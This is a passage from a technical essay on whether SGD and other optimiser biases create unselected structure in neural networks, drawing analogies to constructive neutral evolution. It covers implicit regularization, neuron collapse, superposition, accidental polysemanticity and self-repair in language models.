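Here L is the population loss (the average loss over all possible examples), and E is the average over random batches. The name comes from physics, where random motion can produce a force.

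On a surface where L is constant, only the second term varies, and it is smallest where individual batches produce the smallest gradients. For the two weights, with one example per batch, the term equals η(a² + b²). On the curve this becomes η(a² + 1/a²), which is smallest at a = 1 and a = −1. Following its slope gives the same reduction of 4η² per step as the direct calculation. Larger batches average out more of the noise, so on the surface the term is inversely proportional to the batch size.

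The formula is an approximation, and nobody has proved that SGD always ends where the entropic loss is lowest. Arditi and colleagues therefore tested the formula's predictions against trained networks.

### Structure that the loss did not ask for

For these tests, the team replaced the two weights with two layers that each transform a list of 16 numbers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of trainable weights and adds the result to the input, an arrangement common in modern networks. Setting all the trainable weights to zero therefore solves the task, but so does any pair of layers in which the second reverses the first.

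When the noise was equally strong in all 16 directions, the first layer came close to a pure rotation or reflection, which the second layer undid. Unequal noise had a stranger effect. Suppose the noise in some direction has variance λ and the first layer stretches signals in that direction by a factor s (a singular value of the layer). The entropic term for that direction is proportional to

s² + λ/s²

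which is smallest when s is the fourth root of λ. If one direction has 16 times the noise variance of another, the first layer should stretch it twice as much, and the second layer should undo the stretching. The trained networks followed this law closely.

With unequal noise, weight decay only partly removed this pointless stretching. It moved each stretching factor closer to 1, but the theory predicts that no finite amount of weight decay will bring the factors all the way there. Weight decay did bring both layers close to the zero-weight solution when the noise was equal. In deeper networks, the uneven stretching appeared in the first and last layers, while each layer in between stretched all directions equally.

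The outcome also depended on how the researchers parameterized the weights. They replaced each weight matrix with a product of two matrices, which didn't change the functions the network could compute. The trainable part then shrank almost to zero, even without weight decay. Each factor's gradient contains the other factor, so when both are zero, no example produces a gradient. This is the only point on the surface where the entropic term is zero. After 800,000 steps with equal noise, the trainable parts of the factored network added a signal about 0.2% as large as the input, compared with 91% in the unfactored network. Versions with ReLU units gave similar results.

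The fourth-root pattern is a small but clear example of structure that nothing in the loss favoured. It also makes the layers depend on each other, because deleting one layer's weights would leave the other's stretching uncorrected. In the zero-weight network, a researcher could delete either layer's weights without harm. But the pattern has little complexity. The noise fixes one number for each direction, and the process stops once the weights reach those values, so it lacks the ratchet by which constructive neutral evolution accumulates parts.

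These networks are also very simple. The predictions became less accurate when the inputs and the noise both varied more in some directions than in others, and those directions did not line up. Smaller learning rates did not remove the discrepancy. All the experiments used plain SGD with a constant learning rate, while developers usually train large models with changing learning rates and more elaborate optimisers.

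### A slow second phase of training

The theory of this push began with Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. They studied networks that can fit their training data perfectly, and added fresh random noise to the training labels at every step. They proved that a perfect solution is stable under this procedure only if, compared with nearby perfect solutions, it minimises

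(1/n) Σ ‖∇h(xᵢ, θ)‖²

where h(xᵢ, θ) is the network's output on training example i. The quantity measures how sensitive the outputs are to small changes in the weights. Training therefore has two phases. The network first fits the data, then moves much more slowly across the surface of perfect solutions towards less sensitive ones.

In one experiment, the second phase changed the network's behaviour as well as its weights. The team trained small ReLU networks to draw a curve through 12 points. Networks trained with label noise settled on simple curves from every random start, while those trained without it produced different curves from different starts, with bends that the points did not require. In one run with noise, the error came close to zero early on, and the curve then gradually shortened to a length of about 4.3, compared with 5.2 in a run without noise. All these curves fitted the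 training points, so an optimiser bias determined their shape between the points.

Blanc and colleagues' proof covers about η^(−1.6) steps, where η is the learning rate. The weights move about η^0.4 in that time, a distance that shrinks to nothing as the learning rate falls, so the proof describes only the beginning of their motion. Li and colleagues extended the analysis to η^(−2) steps, long enough for the weights to travel a substantial distance. The noise keeps pushing the weights off the surface by about √η. The effect on their average motion depends on the square of that displacement, η, multiplied by the learning rate, also η. The weights therefore move along the surface by about η² per step and need about η^(−2) steps to travel a substantial distance.

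Fitting the data takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate. The second phase, in which noise moves the network after the loss is flat, takes a number proportional to 1/η². Cutting the learning rate tenfold therefore makes the first phase ten times longer and the second a hundred times longer. At a learning rate of 0.001, the second phase would last on the order of a million steps, and many training runs stop well before that.

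### When the motion is random

Li and colleagues' formula also covers other kinds of noise. In the limit of very small steps, the weights wander at random along the surface only if the noise has a component along it. SGD's noise has no component in directions that leave the network's outputs on the training data unchanged, because moving in those directions changes no example's loss, so no batch has a gradient along them. Noise of equal size in every weight produces a random walk on the surface, together with a push. Evolution strategies perturb all the weights at random in this way, which helps explain how far the weights wandered in Hoy and colleagues' experiment.

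The argument does not apply to directions that are flat only on average, because the gradients of individual examples in those directions cancel only when summed. It also becomes less exact with larger steps, since a network that noise has moved off the surface may return to it at a different point.

Neuroscientists study this kind of random wandering as "representational drift", in which the neurons that respond to a stimulus gradually change while the animal's behaviour does not. Arditi and colleagues describe a model of it by Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, in which a two-layer network with weight decay trains continually to copy its inputs, without label noise. Its best solutions differ only by a rotation of the signals in the hidden layer, and the random order of the inputs makes it wander among them. The wandering stops without weight decay. A likely reason is that weight decay keeps the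 outputs slightly too small, so the examples still produce gradients after the network has learned the task. This is true drift, but it only changes how the same work is divided among the neurons.

### Vanishing and duplicate neurons

In most of the studied cases where noise pushes in a definite direction, it simplifies the network. Li and colleagues studied a task in which only κ of d inputs matter. They proved that SGD with label noise can find the correct rule from a number of examples proportional to κ ln d, because the noise shrinks the weights on irrelevant inputs. Noiseless gradient descent from large starting weights needs a number proportional to d.

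Noise can also remove whole neurons. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) traced this effect to states that SGD cannot leave. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, their gradient is zero on every example, so they stay at zero. If two neurons in a layer have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and remain duplicates.

Noise draws networks towards these states because it weakens as they approach. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal chances. The average over many runs stays the same. But one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so in a typical run it shrinks towards zero. For a single weight whose value at zero is such a state, Chen and colleagues showed that zero attracts the weight if

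L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

where L″(0) is the curvature of the loss at zero, and D″(0) measures how quickly the noise grows as the weight moves away. The noise term is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If the loss falls on both sides of zero, L″(0) is negative and gradient descent pushes the weight away, but strong enough noise still holds it there. The entropic term in the identity task only chose among equally good solutions, whereas this effect can keep a network at a worse one.

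Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two standard image-recognition networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. After training, many layers contained large groups of neurons with nearly identical weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, but batch size had a less consistent effect. In another experiment, the loss and test accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000 steps, but the number of independent neurons kept falling while the learning rate stayed high. Networks that spent longer in this phase reached higher test accuracy after the researchers lowered the learning rate.

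Collapse acts like a ratchet towards simplicity. Wang and Jacot report a related result for deep linear networks, which consist only of matrix multiplications. The rank of such a network is the number of independent directions in which it passes on signals. SGD's noise does not let the network jump from a lower rank to a higher one, although noise of equal size in every weight does. This resembles Stoltzfus's reductive neutral evolution, because removals are more likely than additions. The ratchet is imperfect because networks come close to a collapsed state without quite reaching it, so neurons or directions that would reduce the loss can grow back after the learning rate falls.

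Zhang, Wu and colleagues argue in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) that noise makes a network fastest at learning the kinds of change that many different settings of its weights can produce. In ReLU networks, they say, these tend to be smooth changes, which would be a theoretical reason to expect simplicity in what a network computes, too. Their derivation assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions, but the noise from small batches of real data is not.

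Noise can slow learning without changing which features a network learns. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks that start with very small weights. These networks learn a task one component at a time, from the largest to the smallest. Between components, the network stays near a saddle point (a level place from which the loss falls in some directions), so the loss barely changes. SGD lengthened these stages but kept their order. The noise affecting a component peaked before the network had fully learned it. Without label noise, that noise then died away, and the result was the same as in noiseless training.

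Corlouer and colleagues also cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues on image networks and transformers, the type of network behind language models. When every batch contained new data, networks that switched from high to low noise partway through training reached the same solution as networks trained with low noise throughout. Language model pretraining is roughly similar, because the model sees most of its text only once or a few times. Noise may therefore matter less in pretraining than in fine-tuning, where a model often sees the same examples repeatedly.

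### Flat or sharp solutions

Li and colleagues showed that label noise pushes a network toward lower sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from a solution. Many researchers believe that SGD generally leads to flat solutions, and that these work better on new data.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested this on handwritten digit recognition. At various points in training, they copied the network and continued training each copy with gradient descent on the full dataset, which has no noise and so takes the copy into the nearest valley of the loss. Copies from later points ended in flatter valleys, which means that the original network had been moving from valley to valley. Eventually it stopped moving between valleys, and copies made after that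 misclassified much the same test images. Stronger noise delayed this freezing and led to flatter final solutions.

Two details matter for unselected traits. First, in most settings the network had settled on a valley by the time it reached perfect accuracy on the training images. The loss was still falling then, so the network had not yet begun to drift slowly along a surface of perfect solutions. Second, runs from the same starting weights ended in different places, farther apart when the noise was stronger. The solution the network reached therefore depended partly on chance, though test accuracy varied little.

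SGD's preference for flat solutions, often assumed to be general, depends on a special case. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) gives the solutions that minimise the entropic loss in deep linear networks with noisy labels. These solutions have the smallest gradient fluctuations, but they are also the flattest only if the noise is equally strong in all the network's outputs. Earlier proofs for label noise considered networks with a single output, where this condition holds automatically. If the noise is unequal, SGD can move from a flat solution to a much sharper one, with no upper limit on the sharpness. In a very deep network with two outputs, the sharpness grows roughly in proportion to the ratio between the outputs' noise levels.

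The fourth-root pattern in the identity task is an example. The zero-weight solution is among the flattest, but SGD moves away from it when the noise is unequal. Xu and colleagues also trained several nonlinear networks, including a transformer, and found sharper solutions as the label noise became more unequal. In a linear network, the sharpening stopped when they switched from SGD to noiseless gradient descent. They suggest that language modelling has very unequal noise, because words like "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs. They did not test whether this explains the sharpening that other researchers have seen in transformers.

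Xu and colleagues' result shows that "SGD simplifies" is too general a rule, because the direction in which noise pushes a network depends on how the noise is distributed. The result does not show that SGD builds complex mechanisms, since a sharp solution need not be complex. Shifting scale from one layer to the next can change the sharpness without changing any output.

### Barriers on a level path

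Constructive neutral evolution needs room for change to accumulate, and low-loss solutions seem to offer plenty. Paths of consistently low loss often connect networks trained from different random starts. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) asked why networks in training still stay near one end of such a path.

They illustrate the answer with a valley whose floor is perfectly level but whose walls are steeper in some places than in others. Let y be the position along the floor and x the distance from its centre, and let the loss be

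V = ½g(y)x²

where g(y) is the steepness of the walls. On the centre line the loss is zero everywhere. But noise keeps x away from zero, and the slope then has a part along the valley, which pushes y with a force of −½g′(y)x². As with the two weights, only the square of the random displacement matters, so being on either side of the centre pushes y towards the place where the walls are less steep.

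Di Carlo and colleagues then examined paths between image-recognition networks. The loss stayed low along these paths, while the curvature rose sharply away from the ends. The team placed networks partway along a path and trained them with SGD, returning them to the path after every 15 steps. The networks moved back to the nearer end, even where this slightly increased the loss. They moved faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as one would expect if noise was the cause. Momentum and Adam, two common modifications of SGD, appeared to strengthen the effect.

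The team also trained pairs of networks that shared the early part of training and then saw the data in different orders. The longer the shared part, the less the loss rose along the straight line between the finished networks. The rise in curvature along that line took more shared training to disappear, so noise could still keep the two networks apart when the loss no longer did.

This makes SGD less likely to carry a network along such a path between distant solutions, though the network can still move in some other directions. When Di Carlo and colleagues stopped returning the networks to the path, the networks drifted away from it.

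## Do trained networks carry features that the loss did not need?

In most of the cases researchers have worked out, noise along flat directions simplifies a network. Yet trained networks often look untidy inside. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Dreyer and colleagues of neurons near the end of ResNet50, an image classifier. One neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground.

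A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "mentions a dog". A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. For example, a neuron in an image classifier might respond to both lipstick and boars. It is hard to see how combining these two would help to classify images. Either sharing the neuron lowered the loss indirectly, or the pairing is an accident of training.

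### Sharing that lowers the loss

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The usual explanation is adaptationist, in that networks do this because it lowers the loss. A layer with m neurons has m dimensions, so it has room for only m features that don't interfere with each other. If more than m features would help to lower the loss, the network can gain by letting them overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated this in small networks.

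A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, works through the smallest case. A single neuron has to carry two features, f₁ and f₂, each of which is present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0). Let the neuron's value be

h = f₁ − f₂

and let the network read the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is present, h is 1 and the outputs are 1 and 0, as they should be. If only the second is present, h is −1 and the outputs are 0 and 1. The network goes wrong only when both are present, because they cancel and it reports neither.

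The expected squared error is therefore 2p². If the network used the neuron for one feature and always treated the other as absent, the error would be p. For features present 5% of the time (p = 0.05), sharing the neuron reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half, so training can select for it.

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues worked out which features should share. They treated a layer's dimensions as a budget, with each feature receiving between zero and one dimension. At the lowest loss, the most important features get a whole dimension each and the least important get nothing. In their model, which has to compute a weighted sum of squared inputs, a feature gets part of a dimension if

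2λ/(k − 1) < v < λ

Here v is the feature's importance and λ is a cutoff that depends on how many dimensions are available. The kurtosis, k, measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values, and equals 3 for a bell curve. A feature that is zero nine times out of ten, and otherwise takes one of two equal and opposite values, has k = 10 and shares if its importance is between 22% and 100% of the cutoff. When k is 3 or less, the range is empty and no feature shares.

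Superposition can also cause a weakness that the loss did not favour. An attacker can often make a classifier fail by changing its input very slightly. When features overlap, one small change can disturb many of them at once, and the disturbances can add up. Shi and colleagues report that vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled in the toy networks as superposition formed. They also describe an experiment in which Stevinson and colleagues gave a small classifier as many dimensions as classes. This removed the overlaps, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In these small networks, training selected for superposition, and the vulnerability was a by-product. Researchers still disagree about how much of the vulnerability of large networks comes from superposition.

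### Sharing by accident

Superposition explains why features share neurons: the network has too few to give each feature its own. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a research report by Victor Lecomte and colleagues, shows that features can also share neurons when there are enough for each to have its own.

The network copies n inputs through a hidden layer of m neurons, where m is at least n. Each input is a feature, and only one is on at a time. Feature i has a vector of m weights, wᵢ, which connects it to the neurons. When feature i is on, output j is ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ). The copy is perfect if every vector has length 1 and no two vectors have a positive dot product.

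One way to achieve this is to give each feature its own neuron. Two features can also share a neuron, with weights of 1 and −1, because the output ReLU blocks the negative signal. Shi and colleagues' example uses the same arrangement, but here spare neurons are available and sharing doesn't help. It doesn't hurt either, because the two features never occur together.

Chance decides which features share. The starting weights are random, so each feature has some neuron to which it happens to be most strongly connected. The loss includes a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute weights, which encourages each feature to use few neurons. If we ignore interference between features and a constant factor, a single weight w in feature i's list changes in size at the rate

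d|w|/dt = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)|w| − λ

The first term pushes large weights up faster than small ones, while the penalty pushes all of them down equally. Weights above λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) therefore grow, and the rest shrink. For example, if λ is 0.01 and ‖wᵢ‖² is 0.9, the cutoff is 0.1. A weight of 0.15 grows at a rate of 0.005, and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at the same rate. The cutoff rises as the list approaches length 1, until only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

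Any two features have the same favourite neuron with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

n(n − 1)/2m

With 256 features and 1,024 neurons, this is 32,640/1,024, or about 32 pairs.

Only about half of these collisions should last. If the two weights have the same sign, each feature activates the other's output, which raises the loss, and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU blocks the interference and both features stay. The theory therefore predicts about n²/4m polysemantic neurons, or 16 in this example. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons for the smallest of these networks and 4 for the largest. The counts followed the predicted trend, and the factor of one quarter was fairly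 accurate.

The penalty selects for using few neurons, but nothing in the loss favours putting two particular features on the same one. That pairing comes by chance from the random starting weights, and training then amplifies it. The result resembles drift, although the chance does not come from the sampling of batches. A later version of the work, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* by Lecomte and colleagues, reports that noise in the neurons' activity can have the same effect as the penalty.

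A commenter on the original report suspected that the result depended on the features never occurring together. When two features that share a neuron are both present, their signals cancel, and the resulting error should push them onto separate neurons. The commenter predicted that accidental sharing would become much rarer, and perhaps vanish, if features occurred together often enough. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in real data, but agreed that this needed testing. They also acknowledge that developers seldom use this kind of penalty. The experiment therefore shows that accidental sharing is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary networks.

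### Telling the explanations apart

One way to test whether features share neurons through superposition or by accident is to widen the network. Superposition should end once the network has a dimension for every useful feature, whereas accidental sharing fades slowly. With 256 features, Lecomte and colleagues' formula still predicts one shared neuron in a layer of 16,384. Another test would be to give two features that share a neuron separate neurons and continue training. If the loss falls, the network was short of room, but if it stays the same, the sharing was probably an accident.

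An accident of the starting weights should not recur in a separately trained network, so comparing networks offers another clue. *Signal in the Noise* looked for unrelated features that interfere with each other in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, and found patterns of interference common to both. This suggests that at least the shared patterns have a common cause in the data, the task or the design of the networks.

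All these tests require a list of the network's features, which nobody has for a large model. Shi and colleagues conclude that researchers have not measured how much each cause contributes to polysemantic neurons in trained models. They also describe a cause in which two features occupy perpendicular directions that lie at 45° to the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features without any shortage or collision, and the features do not interfere.

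A neuron that seems to be shared by unrelated concepts may be responding to a single word. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), Ait Hou and Hwa give the example of a neuron that is active for both a lender and a riverside, which may be responding to the word "bank". They tested nine language models with 407 words that have several meanings. Sentences that used the same word in different senses activated more similar sets of neurons than sentences that used different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning. A language model has to process words before it can compute their meanings, so the loss may well have selected for neurons that respond to particular words.

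### Traces of the optimiser

The optimiser itself can create structure that the loss did not need. In a transformer, each layer reads from a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its results to it. A few positions in this list hold values far larger than the rest. In principle, no position should be special, because one could rotate the list and adjust the weights that read and write it without changing the model's outputs.

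In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah at Anthropic traced these outliers to Adam, the optimiser most often used for language models. Adam divides each weight's recent average gradient by an estimate of that gradient's usual size, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. For example, the gradients (5, 0) and (3, 4) have the same length, and plain gradient descent takes equally long steps for both. With a learning rate of α, Adam's first step moves the two weights by α and 0 for the first gradient, and by α and α for the second, which makes the second step 41% longer.

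The Anthropic team ruled out two other possible causes, the layers that rescale the residual stream and the limited precision of computer arithmetic. They then inserted fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the weights that Adam adjusted, and the large values no longer lined up with positions in the stream. The team tentatively concluded that Adam was the cause. The experiment is good evidence for this because the rotations did not change what the network could compute.

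Work with another optimiser supports the same conclusion. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion word fragments. They used Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of rescaling every weight separately. The excess kurtosis of the model's activity, which is zero for a bell curve, was 0.04, compared with more than 1,800 in a standard model. The team also changed the rescaling layers and how the model handles input words, so Muon may not account for the whole difference. Still, the outliers are the clearest case of optimiser bias in large language models, since a model can learn the task without them.

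### The same picture from different machinery

An optimiser can leave traces much less orderly than a few large numbers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw exactly the same picture by different means. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every position produces the whole picture, so a researcher can see everything the network does. Plotting a hidden neuron's activity at every position produces a picture of what that neuron computes.

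The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation, while an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks' weights and added neurons and connections. Nobody set a target, and one lineage produced an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted that network into ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then used SGD to train the same architecture, starting from new random weights, to draw the skull.

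The two skulls look identical, but the networks' hidden neurons produce different patterns. The evolved network had only 24 distinct patterns. Left-right symmetrical ones appeared early and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to parts such as the eyes and mouth. The SGD network had many more patterns, in an irregular patchwork, and the two sides did not become symmetrical until the output layer. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's structure a fractured entangled representation, fractured because separate mechanisms do what one could do, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent.

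The difference showed when the team varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the skull's mouth and another made the skull wink. In the SGD network, changing a weight distorted the picture and nearly always broke its symmetry. The team chose which examples to print, but published the full set.

The SGD network might contain tidy features at an angle to its neurons, like those at 45° in Shi and colleagues' example. To test for this, Kumar and colleagues also changed many weights together, along random directions. The evolved skull still varied in recognisable ways, but the SGD skull did not. Networks built entirely from ReLU units gave similar results.

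The loss compared only pixel colours, so it gave no advantage to drawing the two sides separately or with a common mechanism. The fracturing is probably a by-product of fitting the picture piece by piece from random weights. But the evolved networks differed in more than the training algorithm. They grew from smaller networks that drew other pictures, and users may have indirectly selected for well-organised networks, since these produce more interesting offspring. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the fracturing comes more from pursuing one fixed objective than from SGD, and they expect other algorithms to produce fractured networks under the same conditions.

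Findings from a network that produces one picture also may not apply to language models. Kumar and colleagues give an example from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. It added three pencils, two pens and four erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it did not use one general method of addition. Such failures are harder to find in newer models, which could mean either that the fracturing has gone or that the models have learned to cover every case.

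### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Before asking why training produced a feature, researchers have to check that training produced it. They often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a long list of patterns. Each entry is a candidate feature. A language model writes a description of the feature from examples of text that activate it, then uses the description to judge whether highlighted words in other text also activate it. A high score for accuracy suggests that the feature has a recognisable meaning.

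Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. The trained and random models often scored similarly, especially the larger ones. When the team gave a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, the scores fell nearly to chance. The method therefore detected something real in the random networks, but much of it may have come from the text, whose structure a random network can preserve.

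The features of random and trained networks differed more than their scores did. In random networks, most features in both early and late layers responded to only one or a few word fragments. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of fragments, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

The control works better when researchers know what a network should have learned. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Karvonen and colleagues, who tried to reconstruct the chess board from features that sparse autoencoders had found in models trained on game records. The reconstructions scored 0.85 for a trained network and 0.01 for a random one, where 1 is perfect. A simpler tool, a classifier that read the random network's activity directly, could still mislead. It scored 0.89 at telling whether castling was still allowed, because this depends partly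 on how many moves the players have made.

Even random networks can contain what look like computed results. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with suitable random weights makes every combination of the form "A and B" readable from its activity, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of neurons. Finding a readout for "French and about cooking" in a trained model therefore doesn't show that training built it or that any later layer uses it.

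### How elaborate is the accidental structure?

The best-established accidents are also the simplest. In Lecomte and colleagues' model, a neuron can hold at most two features, one for each sign, so a collision cannot grow beyond two features. Wider networks also have fewer collisions. The outliers that Adam produces affect many layers, but they are just large values in a few positions.

Random layers and the SGD skull have more structural complexity in Arthur's sense, because they contain many different parts, but they need little search complexity. Almost any random choice of suitable weights produces the readable combinations in a random layer, and many different patchworks could draw the skull. Fracturing is therefore the best candidate here for elaborate structure that the loss did not need. However, Kumar and colleagues compared only finished networks, so we can't tell from their comparison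 whether the patchwork accumulated step by step, as the ratchet requires, or was mostly left over from the random starting weights.

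## Does unselected structure become something the network depends on?

If training works like constructive neutral evolution, parts that a network could once lose without harm should become parts it needs, more often than the reverse. In the bread mould *Neurospora*, for example, the protein CYT-18 happened to bind an intron, and this binding became essential only when the intron could no longer fold without it. Researchers test whether a network needs a part by ablation, which means deleting the part, or replacing its output with something uninformative, and measuring how much worse the network does.

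### Two weights for one job

A network with two weights is enough to show how a dependency can form. It multiplies its input x by a and by b and adds the results, and its task is to return x. The output is (a + b)x, so the loss is

L = (1 − a − b)² E[x²]

where E[x²] is the mean squared input. Suppose the network starts at a = 1 and b = 0. It solves the task, and deleting b costs nothing. The point a = b = ½ solves the task equally well, but deleting b there halves the output, and the loss rises to a quarter of the mean squared input. On the line between these points the outputs never change, while the cost of deleting b grows as b² times the mean squared input.

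Whether training moves the network along this line depends on the update rule. Let e be the prediction error on one example (the target minus the output), η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. One step gives

a_new = (1 − ηλ)a + 2ηex

b_new = (1 − ηλ)b + 2ηex

Both weights receive the same gradient, which cancels when we subtract:

a_new − b_new = (1 − ηλ)(a − b)

Without weight decay, a − b stays at 1 however noisy the batches or labels are, so b returns to zero whenever the sum returns to 1. (Noise evened out the two weights in the identity task, but there the network multiplied them together, so each weight's gradient contained the other.) With weight decay, the difference shrinks, halving about every 700 steps if η is 0.1, λ is 0.01 and the mean squared input is 1. Weight decay also holds the sum slightly below 1, which raises the loss by only about six millionths, but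 once the two weights have evened out, deleting b raises the loss by 0.25.

Weight decay, rather than drift, produced this dependency. If "objective" means the computed loss, the dependency is unselected and comes from optimiser bias. If the objective also includes the weight-decay penalty, one could argue that training selected for sharing the job, since sharing lowers a² + b² from 1 to ½. Even then, the dependency is a by-product, because the penalty depends only on the size of the squared weights and not on whether the network can spare one of them. A penalty on |a| + |b| would leave the network roughly where it started, because that sum stays at 1 all the way from one solution to the other.

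Drift could create the same dependency under a different training method. Suppose each step adds independent random noise of variance σ² to each weight, much as evolution strategies do, while the loss keeps the sum near 1. Then b drifts at random, and after t steps, deleting it raises the loss by an expected σ²t/2 times the mean squared input. Deleting b leaves the loss unchanged at only one point on the line, so almost any movement away from that point creates a dependency.

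Neither process is a ratchet, though. The loss is the same everywhere along the line, so the network could return to b = 0 without its loss ever rising. A cell could not do this if each mutation changed only a or only b, because lowering b alone spoils the output. The dependency also does not deepen as parts accumulate. With k weights in parallel, weight decay gives each a value of about 1/k, and deleting one raises the loss by 1/k² of the mean squared input, or 1% for ten weights.

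### How well the five ingredients match

Large networks have plenty of excess capacity in the loose sense of spare weights. In the biological sense, excess capacity must be able to mask future damage, which a neuron with no effect on the output could not do. A part that does its neighbour's job on other inputs, and can take over when the neighbour fails, would be closer to CYT-18.

Epistasis, in which the effect of changing one part depends on the state of another, applies readily to neural networks. Deleting b is harmless when a is 1 but harmful when a is ½, and the same dependence occurs wherever several parts contribute to one output.

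Drift is the weakest match, because SGD's noise has no component along directions that leave the network's output unchanged, and most movement along those directions comes from optimiser bias. Real drift requires either noise that doesn't depend on the loss or directions that are flat only on average, such as the reward-neutral directions in reinforcement learning.

The optimiser's steady biases are a counterpart to mutational bias in evolution, but an unreliable one, because their direction varies. Weight decay spreads a computation across parallel weights, whereas small-batch noise often merges neurons or makes them inactive.

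The loss resembles purifying selection because both oppose harmful changes. But purifying selection can only discard a damaged variant, while the gradient also repairs the damage by adjusting every active part at once. Suppose an experimenter deletes b when a and b are both about ½, then continues training with the settings above. a returns to 0.99 in about 20 steps, far fewer than the dependency took to form.

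Gradient descent also never tests the effect of deleting a component. Cells often lose genes, and purifying selection then removes the lineages that needed them. Training takes small steps, so even if deleting a component would raise the loss a lot, that doesn't affect training unless small changes also raise the loss. A dependency becomes permanent only if every gradual way of removing it would raise the loss.

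### Models that compensate for damage

The best evidence on excess capacity in language models comes from experiments in which removing part of a model barely hurts its performance. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with seven billion weights as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer, which carries information between words, with its output on unrelated prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the right answer than before. Late layers of ordinary neurons, which normally lowered the leading answer's score, also reduced it by less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

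Researchers had already found something similar in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) do most of the copying of the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing these along with the first three does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together, which is the kind of epistasis the ratchet requires.

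The eight backups are hard to find in an intact model, so Gong and colleagues measured how much more each head mattered after the three main heads were removed. This measure identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.67. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but did not reveal the backups, so they respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

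### Did training select for the backups?

The researchers who discovered the backups in GPT-2 suggested that dropout had produced them. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, so a network with backups would achieve a lower loss. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout. They conjectured that gradient descent itself might occasionally break parts of a network, a "natural dropout" that would also make backups useful. This explanation is also adaptationist, and they did not test it.

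Some of the compensation needs no such explanation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from several models and measured the effects on ordinary text. Compensation was common but incomplete, and it varied greatly from word to word. They roughly estimated that up to about 30% of it came from a rescaling step at the end of the network, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the step divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left. Developers include rescaling for other reasons, so this part of the effect is a by-product.

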